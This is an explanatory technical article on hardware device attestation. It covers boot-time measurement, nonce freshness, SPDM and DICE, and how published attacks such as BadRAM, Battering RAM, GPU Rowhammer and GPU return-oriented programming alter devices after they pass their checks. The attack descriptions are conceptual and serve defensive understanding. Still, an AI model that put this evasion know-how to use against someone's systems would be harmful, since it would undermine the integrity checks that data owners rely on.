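# Boot-time measurement versus runtime state in hardware device attestation

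## What does a boot-time measurement prove?

In hardware attestation, a computing device sends signed evidence about its identity and state to another computer, which compares the evidence with expected values. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind much of this technology, says in its specification *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) that the process should establish that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised changes. Organisations use attestation before they hand something valuable to a machine they cannot inspect. A hospital can refuse to send patient records to a computer in an unknown state, and a company can withhold the key to its machine-learning model until the device requesting the model passes attestation.

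Most attestation evidence consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or configuration. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that, for practical purposes, changes if any bit of the input changes. Devices take many of these hashes during startup, before the measured code runs, and keep them until the next restart. A boot-time measurement is therefore good evidence of which code a device started with, but much weaker evidence of what controls the device weeks later, because firmware, settings and memory contents can all change while it stays on.

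The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. The attester is the device that produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to decide, for example, whether to release a key. One machine can act as both verifier and relying party. When they are separate, either the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier (the "background-check" model) or the device gets a result from the verifier and presents it wherever it needs access (the "passport" model).

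### From power-on to an accepted report

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small piece of security hardware that stores keys and signs with them. When a server with a TPM powers on, its processor runs code from read-only memory. That code and the hardware beneath it form the root of trust, which users have to trust because nothing earlier checks it. According to Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, the documentation for a widely used boot firmware on Arm processors, the first boot stage is not measured because it is assumed that nobody can alter it. A root of trust cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it in a signed statement called an endorsement. The endorsement rests on design reviews, factory audits and physical security, which Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) identifies as the points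 where automated checking stops.

The read-only code loads the next stage, the bootloader, and hashes it before letting it run. The bootloader then does the same for the operating system kernel. The order matters because a malicious bootloader that measured itself could submit the hash of a legitimate one. Here, the read-only code records the hash before the bootloader runs, and stores it where the bootloader cannot alter it.

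On a TPM that place is a platform configuration register (PCR). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only send the TPM a hash and ask it to *extend* the register, which means computing

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If the register starts at P₀, the bootloader's hash is m₁ and the kernel's hash is m₂, the register holds

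P₂ = H(H(P₀ ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂)

once the kernel is ready to start. Leave out a stage, add one or swap two, and the result differs. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, the value therefore stands for one particular sequence of extensions (strictly, this holds as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash). A malicious kernel can extend the register as often as it likes, but it has no practical way to steer the register to the value that an honest kernel would have produced. The PCRs that record the boot go back to their starting value only when the platform restarts.

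A single accumulated value is hard to interpret, so the firmware also keeps an event log that lists the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection, since anyone can replay it through the formula and check whether the result matches the value in the register. Trusted Firmware-A uses one register for firmware images and another for "critical data", such as the fuses that show whether a chip is in secure mode, the list of hardware-fault workarounds applied at reset, and the counters that show whether firmware is out of date.

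The TPM does not take measurements itself. Birkholz and colleagues point out that another component has to supply them, so the TPM and the firmware that does the hashing produce the evidence together. A flaw in that firmware gives the TPM wrong values to sign, and the signature will still be valid.

To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before. The TPM signs a structure containing the nonce and a digest of the selected PCRs. Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote* lists the other fields, including a clock reading, a count of resets and a firmware version. The verifier then confirms that the signature comes from a key that the manufacturer's certificates tie to a genuine device, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the event log reproduces the signed digest. Last, it compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it accepts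 as good, which the manufacturer usually publishes. A policy can accept any member of a set, or any version number within a range, rather than requiring one exact value. If everything passes, the verifier issues its result and the relying party releases the key.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), another common scheme, lets a host request certificates and measurements from a component such as a network card or an accelerator. DMTF, an industry association for systems management, released version 1.4.0 of its *SPDM Specification* in May 2025, and the specifications became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. Devices in use can lag behind the standard. NVIDIA (2025), for example, documents network devices that supply their measurements over SPDM 1.1, with separate commands for fetching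 certificates and measurements.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) builds the measurement into the device's keys. Each boot layer hashes the next layer and combines the hash with a secret to derive a new secret, from which the next layer gets its keys. Modified firmware therefore gets different keys and cannot impersonate the original. Each layer also signs evidence about the next, so a verifier has to check the chain from the bottom up. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a public review draft, requires the evidence to include everything used to derive a layer's secret.

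Keys tied to code don't prove that the code is unaltered at runtime, because each key is derived when a layer loads. If an attacker later alters that layer in memory, the altered code can keep using the key that the original code received. The draft allows for this with a flag named notRuntimeMeasured, which indicates that nothing measures a component after it is loaded into memory.

### A fresh signature on an old measurement

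The nonce prevents replay, in which an attacker records a good report and sends it again after tampering with the device. The verifier knows that the device signed the report after the nonce was created, which may have been a second ago.

The verifier cannot tell from the nonce when the device took the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues describe the time that a nonce establishes as "rough" because it covers the whole set of claims at once and does not distinguish when a value was created from when the device collected it for signing. They give the example of a device that takes its measurements at boot and saves them until it has a network connection and a nonce. Some delay is built into measured boot, since the device usually cannot yet assemble signed evidence when the read-only code hashes the bootloader. But the delay is not limited to a few seconds, and a server that has been up for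 a month will sign month-old hashes.

The clock reading in the TPM's signed structure is taken at signing, and no field records when a given hash entered a register. A verifier that keeps old reports can use the reset count to put limits on the age of the boot measurements. If the count is the same as in last week's report, the device has not rebooted since, and the measurements are at least a week old. If the count has gone up, they are at most a week old. The count does not show what has happened to the firmware since the measurements were taken.

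An invented example makes the intervals concrete. The labels in the last column are the ones RFC 9334 uses for events.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026, 08:00:00 | The server powers on | |
| 2 March, 08:00:01 | Boot code hashes the firmware and extends a PCR | VG (value generated) |
| 16 March, 03:00:00 | Somebody changes the running firmware | |
| 30 March, 12:00:00 | The verifier sends a nonce | NS (nonce sent) |
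| 30 March, 12:00:01 | The server signs its report | EG (evidence generation) |
| 30 March, 12:00:02 | The verifier accepts the report | RG (result generation) |
| 30 March, 12:05:00 | The relying party releases a decryption key | OP (operation performed) |
| 30 March, 18:00:00 | The server finishes its work with the key | |

Security engineers call the period between checking something and relying on it a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. This timeline contains two. The measurement-to-report window runs from 2 March to noon on 30 March, which is 28 days and four hours. The report-to-use window runs from noon to 18:00 that day, about six hours.

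The change on 16 March falls in the measurement-to-report window. Every check that the verifier makes at noon on 30 March succeeds: the signature is valid, the nonce matches and the hash equals the reference value. The hash correctly identifies the firmware that booted on 2 March, but the server no longer runs that firmware.

Birkholz and colleagues give the arithmetic that separates the age of the signature from the age of the measurement. To test whether the evidence itself is fresh, the verifier checks

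RG − NS < threshold

In the example the left side is two seconds, which would satisfy almost any policy. To test whether the measured value is recent, the verifier has to add the time that passed on the device between measuring and signing:

(RG − NS) + (EG − VG) < threshold

This gives 28 days, four hours and two seconds, so a verifier with a one-day limit would reject the report. The sum slightly overstates the true age because the verifier cannot determine when between NS and RG the device signed, and so counts the whole interval. However, only the device can supply EG − VG, so the verifier has to trust that value, and a standard TPM report does not include it.

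RFC 9334 describes two other ways of establishing time, but neither removes the difficulty by itself. With synchronised clocks, a device can timestamp each measurement separately, which would show its age directly, but many protected execution environments have no trustworthy clock. A central service can also broadcast markers called epoch IDs for devices to include in their evidence in place of a nonce. Epoch IDs are easier to manage across a large fleet, but they date the signing as roughly as a nonce does.

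Suppose instead that the change had happened at 15:00 on 30 March. The report would have been entirely accurate when the server signed it, but false three hours later, while the server still held the key. Better measurement cannot close this gap, called the report-to-use window. RFC 9334 acknowledges that a device may change state immediately after producing its evidence, so the goal is only to shorten the interval to one the relying party will accept. An expiry time on the attestation result is the usual way to do this. Passport arrangements need particular care because a device can cache one result and present it to several relying parties over hours or days.

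Repeating attestation can shorten both the measurement-to-report window and the report-to-use window, but only if the device takes new measurements. In the Trusted Computing Group's periodic recheck model, a recheck may cause the device to collect new claims or to assert the old ones again. If a server only re-signs its boot-time hashes every hour, the report-to-use window nominally shrinks, but the measurement-to-report window grows by an hour each time. How often to re-attest therefore matters only for devices that measure again, and SPDM lets components indicate whether they can.

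The Trusted Computing Group calls evidence "fresh" only if it matches the device's actual state at the moment of appraisal, and "recent" if the device collected it a short time ago. A verifier relies on recentness when it cannot determine freshness. A nonce alone proves less than either, because it dates only the signature.

### Three kinds of later change

How much the time between measurement and report matters depends on what can change during it. A device can change after measurement in three ways: through authorised updates, through code and settings loaded after boot, and through unauthorised modification.

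When an authorised update installs manufacturer-signed firmware without restarting the machine, the boot-time hash still describes the old firmware. The Trusted Computing Group framework gives an example in which a verifier receives evidence about a component and a service provider then updates that component, making the evidence stale. The update service notifies the part of the device that takes measurements, which measures again and sends a new report. This remedy works only if whoever changes the firmware sends the notice. Some newer chips avoid depending on notices by keeping a journey measurement, a running hash of every firmware version since the last cold boot.

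The boot record does not cover code and settings loaded after boot, which can include processor microcode patches, drivers and debug switches. In Trusted Firmware-A, only the first two boot stages take measurements, and the runtime firmware that follows them neither loads nor measures images. An operating system can continue measuring after that. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) uses a Linux component called the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes selected files when a program opens or runs them and can extend the hashes into a TPM register. Each hash covers the file at that moment, not the memory of the running process afterwards. Settings are harder to measure than code because a debug switch can be turned on without changing any image. Trusted Firmware-A recommends measuring debug settings and security policies that must stay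 valid "during boot and runtime", but a hash taken at boot covers only their state at boot.

Attestation most needs to catch unauthorised modification. An attacker exploits a flaw in running code and alters the code, or the data that controls it, directly in memory. No loader runs, so nothing hashes the change or extends a register. Thomas and colleagues call mechanisms that record information only at boot "untimely" for this reason, and note that the problem is worst on systems that run for a long time between restarts. Servers usually run this way. Confidential computing, in which the processor protects a virtual machine's memory from the host that runs it, does not remove the risk. Thomas and colleagues observe that Linux inside such a virtual machine is as vulnerable to malicious input and rootkits (malware that hides inside the kernel) as Linux running normally.

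Many devices also check a digital signature before they load code, which is different from measuring it. The check blocks code that lacks an approved signature but, on its own, leaves no record for a remote verifier, whereas measured boot records what ran without blocking anything. A device can do both, and when both features are on, Trusted Firmware-A authenticates an image before measuring it.

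A signature check at load time stops forged updates and tampered drivers or microcode patches, provided that the device applies the check to every route by which code can arrive. It lets authorised updates through, as intended. It does not prevent changes to settings that need no signed file, or changes that an attacker makes to code in memory after the check has passed. It therefore covers part of the second group of changes, but almost no unauthorised modification except where the attacker has to bring in new code through the loader.

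A boot-time check lets through signed firmware with a known vulnerability. A signature proves that the manufacturer approved an image at the time of release and that nobody has altered it since. If researchers later find a serious flaw in the image, its signature remains valid. An attacker who cannot forge firmware can install the genuine old version and exploit the flaw, and the hash will match a reference value that the manufacturer once published.

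Manufacturers defend against this with version numbers. A device can hold a counter that only goes up and refuse any firmware below it. Under DICE, the evidence can include a security version number, and a verifier can demand a minimum. The DICE Attestation Architecture draft also lets an issuer put a description of bad firmware on a revocation list, so that a verifier rejects every device whose evidence matches it. Both verifier checks rely on the version named in the evidence. Suppose a server boots version 9 and then allows someone to load a signed but vulnerable version 6 while it is running. Unless something on the device measures the replacement, the next report will still name version 9, with a new signature and the correct nonce.

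## Can a device pass its boot checks and be altered afterwards?

Yes, and an attacker can do it without replacing any firmware. Since 2024, researchers have published attacks that change what a machine does while all its boot measurements stay correct. The most direct one uses a circuit board costing less than 50 euros that behaves normally while a server starts and changes its behaviour later. Others need no physical access, only an ordinary program running on a graphics processor (GPU) or a malformed input to one.

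### One memory cell with two addresses

AMD's confidential-computing technology, SEV-SNP, protects whole virtual machines from the operator of the server. Intel has SGX for individual programs and TDX for virtual machines. In each of them the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips. Encryption alone hides the data, but it doesn't stop somebody from overwriting the encrypted contents or putting back an old copy. As Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, explains, the original SGX detected both forms of tampering, but its method severely limited how much memory it could protect. Later designs handle far more memory because they gave up some of that protection. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare what the encryption in each design still guarantees:

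| Technology | Detects altered contents (integrity) | Detects old contents put back (freshness) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, original version | Yes | Yes |
| Intel SGX, scalable version | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | No | No |
| Arm CCA | No | No |

The newer designs make up for the missing guarantees with access rules. On an AMD server, a table records which pages of memory belong to a confidential virtual machine, and the processor blocks the host's software from writing to them. The rules apply to addresses, so if two addresses lead to the same memory cells, protecting one leaves the data exposed through the other. Security researchers call such a pair an alias.

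BadRAM, an attack disclosed in December 2024, created aliases by giving the server a false description of its memory. Every memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size and layout. The server reads this chip at startup but cannot authenticate its contents. If the chip lists twice the module's real capacity, the processor uses an extra address bit that the module ignores, so two addresses that differ only in that bit reach the same cells.

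The attacker needed about $10 of equipment and physical access to a memory module once, which a dishonest data-centre employee or somebody in the supply chain could have. After that, software on the host was enough. Wilke and his co-authors also found at least two commercial modules whose description chip had no write protection. An attacker might be able to skip the physical step with such modules, although these two did not fit their test servers.

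They used the aliases to defeat attestation on a server with an AMD EPYC processor. When such a server creates a confidential virtual machine, a separate security processor hashes the machine's initial memory. It stores the resulting hash, called the launch digest, in an encrypted page of main memory. A malicious host could use an alias to replace that page with an older copy containing the digest of an approved image. The attestation report then carried the approved digest, even though the virtual machine had started from a different image. Wilke concludes that an attacker could change a protected virtual machine at will without changing its report.

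The security processor measured the altered image correctly, but the attacker then replaced the stored launch digest with an old copy. The digest was in memory whose encryption could not detect the replacement. A TPM keeps its registers in a separate chip, which main-memory aliases do not reach.

Intel's scalable SGX and TDX already searched for aliases at startup, so BadRAM did not work against them. AMD added a similar search. Its December 2024 bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, rates the flaw as medium severity (5.3 out of 10), lists new firmware for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors, and recommends memory modules that lock their description chip. A new bit in the attestation report, ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, lets a verifier confirm that the search took place. AMD defines the bit as set once the search has finished without finding an alias,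 and cleared by every system reset.

Searching for memory aliases at startup is a good defence against BadRAM, because the false memory size has to be in place when the server starts and the aliases it creates stay there. But in slides from May 2025, De Meulemeester and colleagues had already put "TOCTOU?" (time of check to time of use) next to the boot-time search, raising the question of whether aliases could be introduced after the check.

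### An interposer that waits until after boot

Several of the same researchers published Battering RAM later that year. Their device is an interposer, a small board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can manipulate the signals passing through it. The researchers say it behaves "transparently during startup" and passes all trust checks (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Later, at the flip of a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

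The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. It requires more access than BadRAM because the attacker must reach the motherboard and leave a device there. KU Leuven, where much of the team works, says this could happen through maintenance staff or government surveillance, for example, and that the attack leaves no trace.

On an AMD server, the alias search runs at startup, finds nothing and sets its bit. If the interposer changes its behaviour an hour later, nothing in AMD's definition would clear the bit, because the search has completed since the last reset and there were no aliases when it ran. A verifier that sends a new nonce gets a new signature on the startup result. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks, reports that aliasing at runtime defeats the firmware defences that the vendors had deployed against BadRAM.

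On Intel servers, an attacker may also be able to forge the report's signature. Intel (2025) acknowledges that Battering RAM gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that an attacker can use it to target SGX attestation keys. Anyone who obtains such a key can sign any report, so a signed report would no longer be reliable evidence even of how the machine booted.

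A single check cannot catch this because it tests how addresses map to memory cells at one moment. One test was enough for BadRAM because the mapping was wrong from startup onwards, but an attacker with an interposer chooses when the mapping changes, so a clean result at 08:00 does not show that the mapping is still correct at 08:05. Repeating the search would help only if an alias were active during one of the searches, and an attacker who could predict them could switch the interposer off in time. Boot-time searches are still worth having because they add little overhead and stop simpler attacks. *DisARMed* (2026), which demonstrates memory aliasing on Arm processors from an ordinary program without kernel access, includes an alias detector that adds about a second to startup.

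A stronger defence checks the data every time the processor reads it. Intel says an integrity mode in the memory encryption of its fifth-generation Xeon processors and of Xeon 6 models with performance cores can provide "additional protection" against aliasing. However, an integrity check doesn't by itself guarantee that the data is current. According to Wilke, TDX stores a 28-bit check value in the same memory as the data it protects, so an interposer might be able to replay old data together with its matching check value. Intel notes that Fortanix, a security company, has described a potential attack of this type. De Meulemeester and colleagues see two principled remedies: strong cryptography, which Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned in their scalable designs, and building memory into the processor package, which limits the memory's size and flexibility.

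Neither AMD nor Intel treats Battering RAM as a flaw it has to fix. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. Intel did not plan to issue a vulnerability number, since it had stated in 2021 that this type of encryption gives no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. A month later, AMD took the same position on an interposer attack against the newer DDR5 memory in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

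As the vendors say, they excluded such attacks in advance. AMD's stated reason, as Wilke quotes it, was that attacks on the memory bus of a running machine are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". A board that costs less than 50 euros weakens the claim about resources, but an attacker still needs local access. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. A verifier therefore has to find out who can open the server, which it can't learn from a hash of the firmware.

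### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and needs regular refreshing. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough between refreshes, neighbouring rows lose charge faster and some of their bits flip. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers had studied it on ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate GPU.

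They assume the attacker is another customer who shares the GPU in alternating time slices and has only normal user rights. They tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs for about 30 hours per bank, with error correction switched off. The RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, produced eight bit flips. A laptop RTX 3080 and a data-centre A100, which uses a different memory type, HBM2e, produced none.

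A single bit flip removed nearly all the accuracy of each of five image classifiers. The researchers ran the classifiers with weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, in which one bit near the start of each number has by far the largest effect on its size. Flipping that bit turned a small weight into an enormous one. With the most harmful flip, ResNet50 fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.02%, and the other four classifiers ended at 0.12% or below. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but with one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. Two other flips landed in less significant bits and had almost no effect, and none of the eight flips landed in the critical bit of 32-bit weights.

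A bit flip of this kind doesn't change the GPU's firmware, so firmware hashes taken before and after it would be identical. A report signed afterwards would pass every check described so far, even while the classifier gave useless answers. If the customer had hashed the weights when loading them, that hash wouldn't reveal the flip either, because the bit changed later.

Newer attacks produce far more flips and go after more valuable targets. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues examined 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory to measure how widespread the problem is, according to *GPU Memory Exploits*, which summarizes their work and a related attack named GeForge. They also used a flip to corrupt a page table, the structure that translates a program's addresses into physical memory locations. This let the program read and write all of the host computer's memory through the GPU. Infosecurity Magazine's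 *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes a third attack, GPUBreach, which exposed cryptographic keys and, under certain conditions, the weights of large language models.

The largest increase so far comes from Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, who found a way to access the critical rows much more intensively. They collected the published results for the RTX A6000:

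| Attack | Bit flips per bank | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | 114,488 |

The earlier figures come from each team's own paper, so small differences between rows mean little, but the jump in the last row is too large to dismiss for that reason. GPUThor also worked on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 was the most vulnerable, with about 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, which approaches the worst published results for ordinary DDR4 memory.

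### What error correction stops

NVIDIA confirmed the GPUHammer findings, and its main recommendation against Rowhammer is to enable error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data. Lin and colleagues inferred from their GPUThor experiments that these cards use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. That is enough to correct one flipped bit in the group and detect two, but three flipped bits can cause ECC to "correct" the wrong bit and let the computation continue.

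ECC would have corrected all eight of the original GPUHammer flips, because each was a single-bit error. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. It also reduces the card's usable memory by about 6.5%. Many systems leave ECC off by default.

ECC is not enough against GPUThor. With ECC off, the four cards showed 387 double flips and two triple flips within single 16-byte groups. The researchers then turned ECC on in the A6000, the only card where they could do so. Across four banks, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. They could cause a detected error about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset.

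Even when the error was detected, programs on the GPU could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them, and the researchers used that interval to gain full control of the host. This worked only on hosts that had disabled the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. Using the silent error, they took over the host even with the IOMMU on.

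Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards that the team tested. HBM is the memory in data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100, but error correction inside recent HBM chips can hide single flips, so the HBM result is only partly reassuring. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, so a stranger's program can't share a memory bank with the victim. In the 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues concluded that this blocks their attack between customers, and left other attacks in that mode for future work.

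### Unmodified code on an unintended path

An attacker can also change the order in which a program's code runs without changing the code itself. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) shows that attackers can do this on NVIDIA GPUs through buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. If a vulnerable GPU program processes input that the attacker can influence, the attacker needs neither physical access to the machine nor an account on it.

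When a program calls a function, it saves a return address so that it knows where to continue afterwards. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) explains that each GPU thread keeps these addresses in memory at predictable positions, close to its other local data. In its example, a matrix multiplication takes its size from the input without checking it against the space available. An oversized input overwrites the saved return address, and when the function finishes, the GPU continues from a place the attacker chose. The attacker can then string together fragments of the existing program to make it do something its developers never intended, a technique called return-oriented programming that has long been known on ordinary processors.

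NVIDIA's GPU memory lacks the no-execute bit that ordinary processors use to mark memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running. An attacker can therefore write new instructions into a data area and have the GPU run them, as well as reuse the program's own code.

Earlier GPU attestation research concentrated on checking a program's binary when the GPU loads it. An attack that only reuses code passes that check, because the GPU still holds the approved binary and every instruction that runs comes from it. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the attack "entirely undetectable" by load-time attestation. They reproduced it on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other embedded devices, to show that their own system could detect it by recording the path a program takes. Most of them work at NVIDIA, and they treat the hijacking of GPU programs as a practical threat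 today, though their paper is not an official reply from the company.

Guo and colleagues show that a vulnerable program can be hijacked, but not that many deployed programs are vulnerable. Some probably are. Much GPU software uses C and C++, which do not prevent such overflows, and *CuSafe*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, states that memory-corruption bugs increasingly affect machine-learning and scientific programs on GPUs. The paper describes existing tools for catching these bugs as impractical because the tools are too slow or depend on hardware or software that standard GPUs lack.

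### What hashing the firmware again would reveal

If a device could hash its running firmware again whenever a verifier asked, the new hash would reveal a change if the altered bytes were in the hashed region, were still present, and reached the hashing component with their true values. This would detect the replacement of firmware version 9 with a vulnerable version 6, or a patch that an attacker had written over firmware code in memory. It would detect malicious microcode only if the measurement also covered microcode. A signature-checking flaw disclosed by AMD could have allowed a local administrator to load such microcode.

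A new firmware hash would miss the bit flips and the GPU hijack, because neither alters firmware. Hashing more of the memory would help detect some of these changes. Model weights normally stay constant while a model answers queries, so a device could hash them again and compare the result with the original file's hash, though it would have to read the whole model to do so. Return addresses, page tables and the data areas where an attacker might place new instructions change constantly during normal operation, so they have no single correct hash. A sudden rise in the GPU's count of corrected errors can reveal a bit-flip attack in progress, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

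Memory aliasing is harder to detect by hashing. A hash of the memory module's description chip could have revealed BadRAM's false size, but a firmware hash does not include that chip. Battering RAM may leave no altered code or configuration. If the component computing the hash reads main memory through the interposer, the attacker could in principle supply a clean copy for hashing and a different one for execution.

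## Can a device be asked for fresh measurements, or locked against changes?

Both are possible if the manufacturer has built in the feature. SPDM, the protocol that hosts use to request measurements from components, lets a device declare that it will hash itself again on every request. TDISP, the Trusted Execution Environment (TEE) Device Interface Security Protocol, is part of PCI Express, the standard connection between processors and devices. It locks a device's configuration before a confidential virtual machine starts using the device, and cuts off the device's access to the virtual machine's private memory if that configuration later changes.

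### What a host can request

A host requests measurements from a device by sending a GET_MEASUREMENTS message. Under version 1.4.0 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), it can ask how many measurement blocks the device holds, request one block by number, or request all of them. To get a signature, the host includes a 32-byte nonce. The device replies with a MEASUREMENTS message containing the blocks, its own random number and the signature. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, produces that signature on some data-centre chips, and NVIDIA's GPUs return their measurement records through the same exchange.

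Each block carries a type code for what it describes. Four type codes cover a device's software and settings: immutable code in read-only memory, mutable firmware, hardware configuration (such as pins wired to select a setting) and firmware configuration (such as a policy that an administrator can change). Others identify version numbers, debug modes, and manifests that describe the remaining blocks. DMTF defined no type code specifically for the working memory of a running program, where an attacker would change return addresses or page tables.

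Manufacturers decide what to measure within these categories. For one network adapter, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists a version number in block 1, a hash of one firmware component in block 2 and a hash of the platform maker's firmware configuration in block 3. Another device may use the same block numbers for something else, so a verifier needs a manifest or the manufacturer's documentation to interpret them.

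The verifier also needs to know which copy of the firmware the device hashes. If the device hashes the image in flash storage each time, even fresh measurements will not reveal an attacker's patch to the copy running in memory.

### Old hashes and new ones

Before a device returns any measurements, it describes its abilities in a CAPABILITIES message. The field MEAS_CAP shows whether it can return measurements and whether it can sign them. If a separate bit, MEAS_FRESH_CAP, is 1, the device must be able to recompute all its measurements without a reset, and must always return fresh ones. If the bit is 0, the device may return measurements that it computed during its last reset, so a host that needs fresh values has to reset the device and ask again.

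If the server in the earlier timeline had been an SPDM device with the bit set to 1, it would have hashed its firmware again at noon on 30 March, two weeks after somebody changed it. The result would not have matched the reference value, provided the device hashed the running copy. With the bit set to 0, it could have returned the hash from 2 March under a new signature and still complied with the standard.

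The bit covers all of a device's measurements, so a device that can rehash its firmware but not its hardware settings must report 0. Measurement blocks have no field for the time of measurement, so the host cannot tell which values are recent.

In SPDM 1.4.0, the device's signature covers the capability messages as well as the measurements, so an attacker on the connection cannot change a capability bit from 0 to 1 without invalidating the signature. This does not help if the attacker controls the firmware that answers SPDM requests, because that firmware could save the correct hash from boot and return it every time. Recomputed measurements are therefore much better evidence when the hashes come from separate hardware that the firmware cannot tamper with.

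A host can request measurements of firmware that is not running yet. If an update is pending and the host sets the NewMeasurementRequested bit, the device returns the values that will apply after the update. The signature covers both the request and the response. A remote verifier has to check the bit before treating the values as current, because a valid, newly signed report may describe the pending firmware.

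### Changes during and after the exchange

A host can save signing time by collecting blocks one by one and asking for a signature only on the last response, which then covers the whole series. But the device may change partway through. If a firmware update takes effect after the host reads the firmware hash but before it reads the configuration hash, the signed series combines the old firmware with the new configuration, a state the device may never have been in.

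DMTF added a two-bit "Content changed" field to the signed response for this reason. The value 01 means the device detected a change to a measurement block it had already returned, and 10 means it detected no change. The value 00 means the device does not detect such changes, so it is not evidence that the blocks stayed the same.

Over longer periods, a host can open a secure session with the device and subscribe to events, which are notifications from the device. A MeasurementChanged event identifies the blocks that have changed, which the host can then request. A MeasurementPreUpdate event identifies the blocks that a pending update will change, and the host can request the new values in advance and compare them with its reference values. If the host finds them unacceptable, it can end the session, but it cannot stop the update. The device should wait only until the host acknowledges the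 event, ends the session or exceeds a time limit set by the implementer.

Events carry consecutive numbers, so the host can notice a missing one. But a device that hashes its firmware only at reset has no new measurement to report when an attacker patches the running copy, so it sends no event. A session without events is therefore weak evidence that the firmware is unchanged, unless the host knows how the device detects changes.

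SPDM also requires devices to support a cruder signal. When a device completes a runtime update that affects its measurements, it must reject or ignore any further requests outside a session until the host restarts the protocol from its first message. Within a session, the outcome depends on TerminationPolicy, which the host sets when it opens the session. If it is 0, the device must end the session once the update has taken effect. If it is 1, the device follows its own policy, and might end the session only if the firmware's security version changes.

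A host that chose 0 and still has a working session therefore has evidence, without requesting new hashes, that no such update has been completed since the session began. However, the rule applies only to code and configuration updates that the device itself carries out, so an attacker who writes directly into memory would not trigger it.

SPDM can give the fullest history for debug access, which lets an engineer or attacker inspect a running device and, if the access is invasive, alter it. One measurement has separate bits for whether invasive debugging is active now, has been active since the last reset, and has ever been active since the device left manufacturing. If somebody briefly enables it on Tuesday and the device isn't reset, Wednesday's report will show the first bit clear and the other two set. A device can also keep a measurement extension log, which lists events such as firmware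 updates and uses a running hash, like a PCR's, to make tampering detectable. The manufacturer decides which events go into the log.

Most of these features are optional, and they cover different periods:

| SPDM 1.4.0 feature | Required? | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed measurements | Optional | The moment of hashing |
| "Content changed" field | Detection is optional, since a device may answer 00 | From the first request in a series to the signed response |
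| MeasurementChanged event | Optional, even on devices that send events | From subscription to the end of the session |
| MeasurementPreUpdate event | Optional, even on devices that send events | The time before a pending update takes effect |
| Interruption after a runtime update | Required, though a host can relax it within a session | From the start of the connection or session |
| Debug history | Optional | Since the last reset, or since manufacturing |
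| Measurement extension log | Optional | Since the last reset, or longer if the device preserves the log |

Every device that sends events must support EventLost, which notifies the host that it has missed other events. It is the only required notice that relates to measurements, and it does so only indirectly.

### What NVIDIA's capability list leaves open

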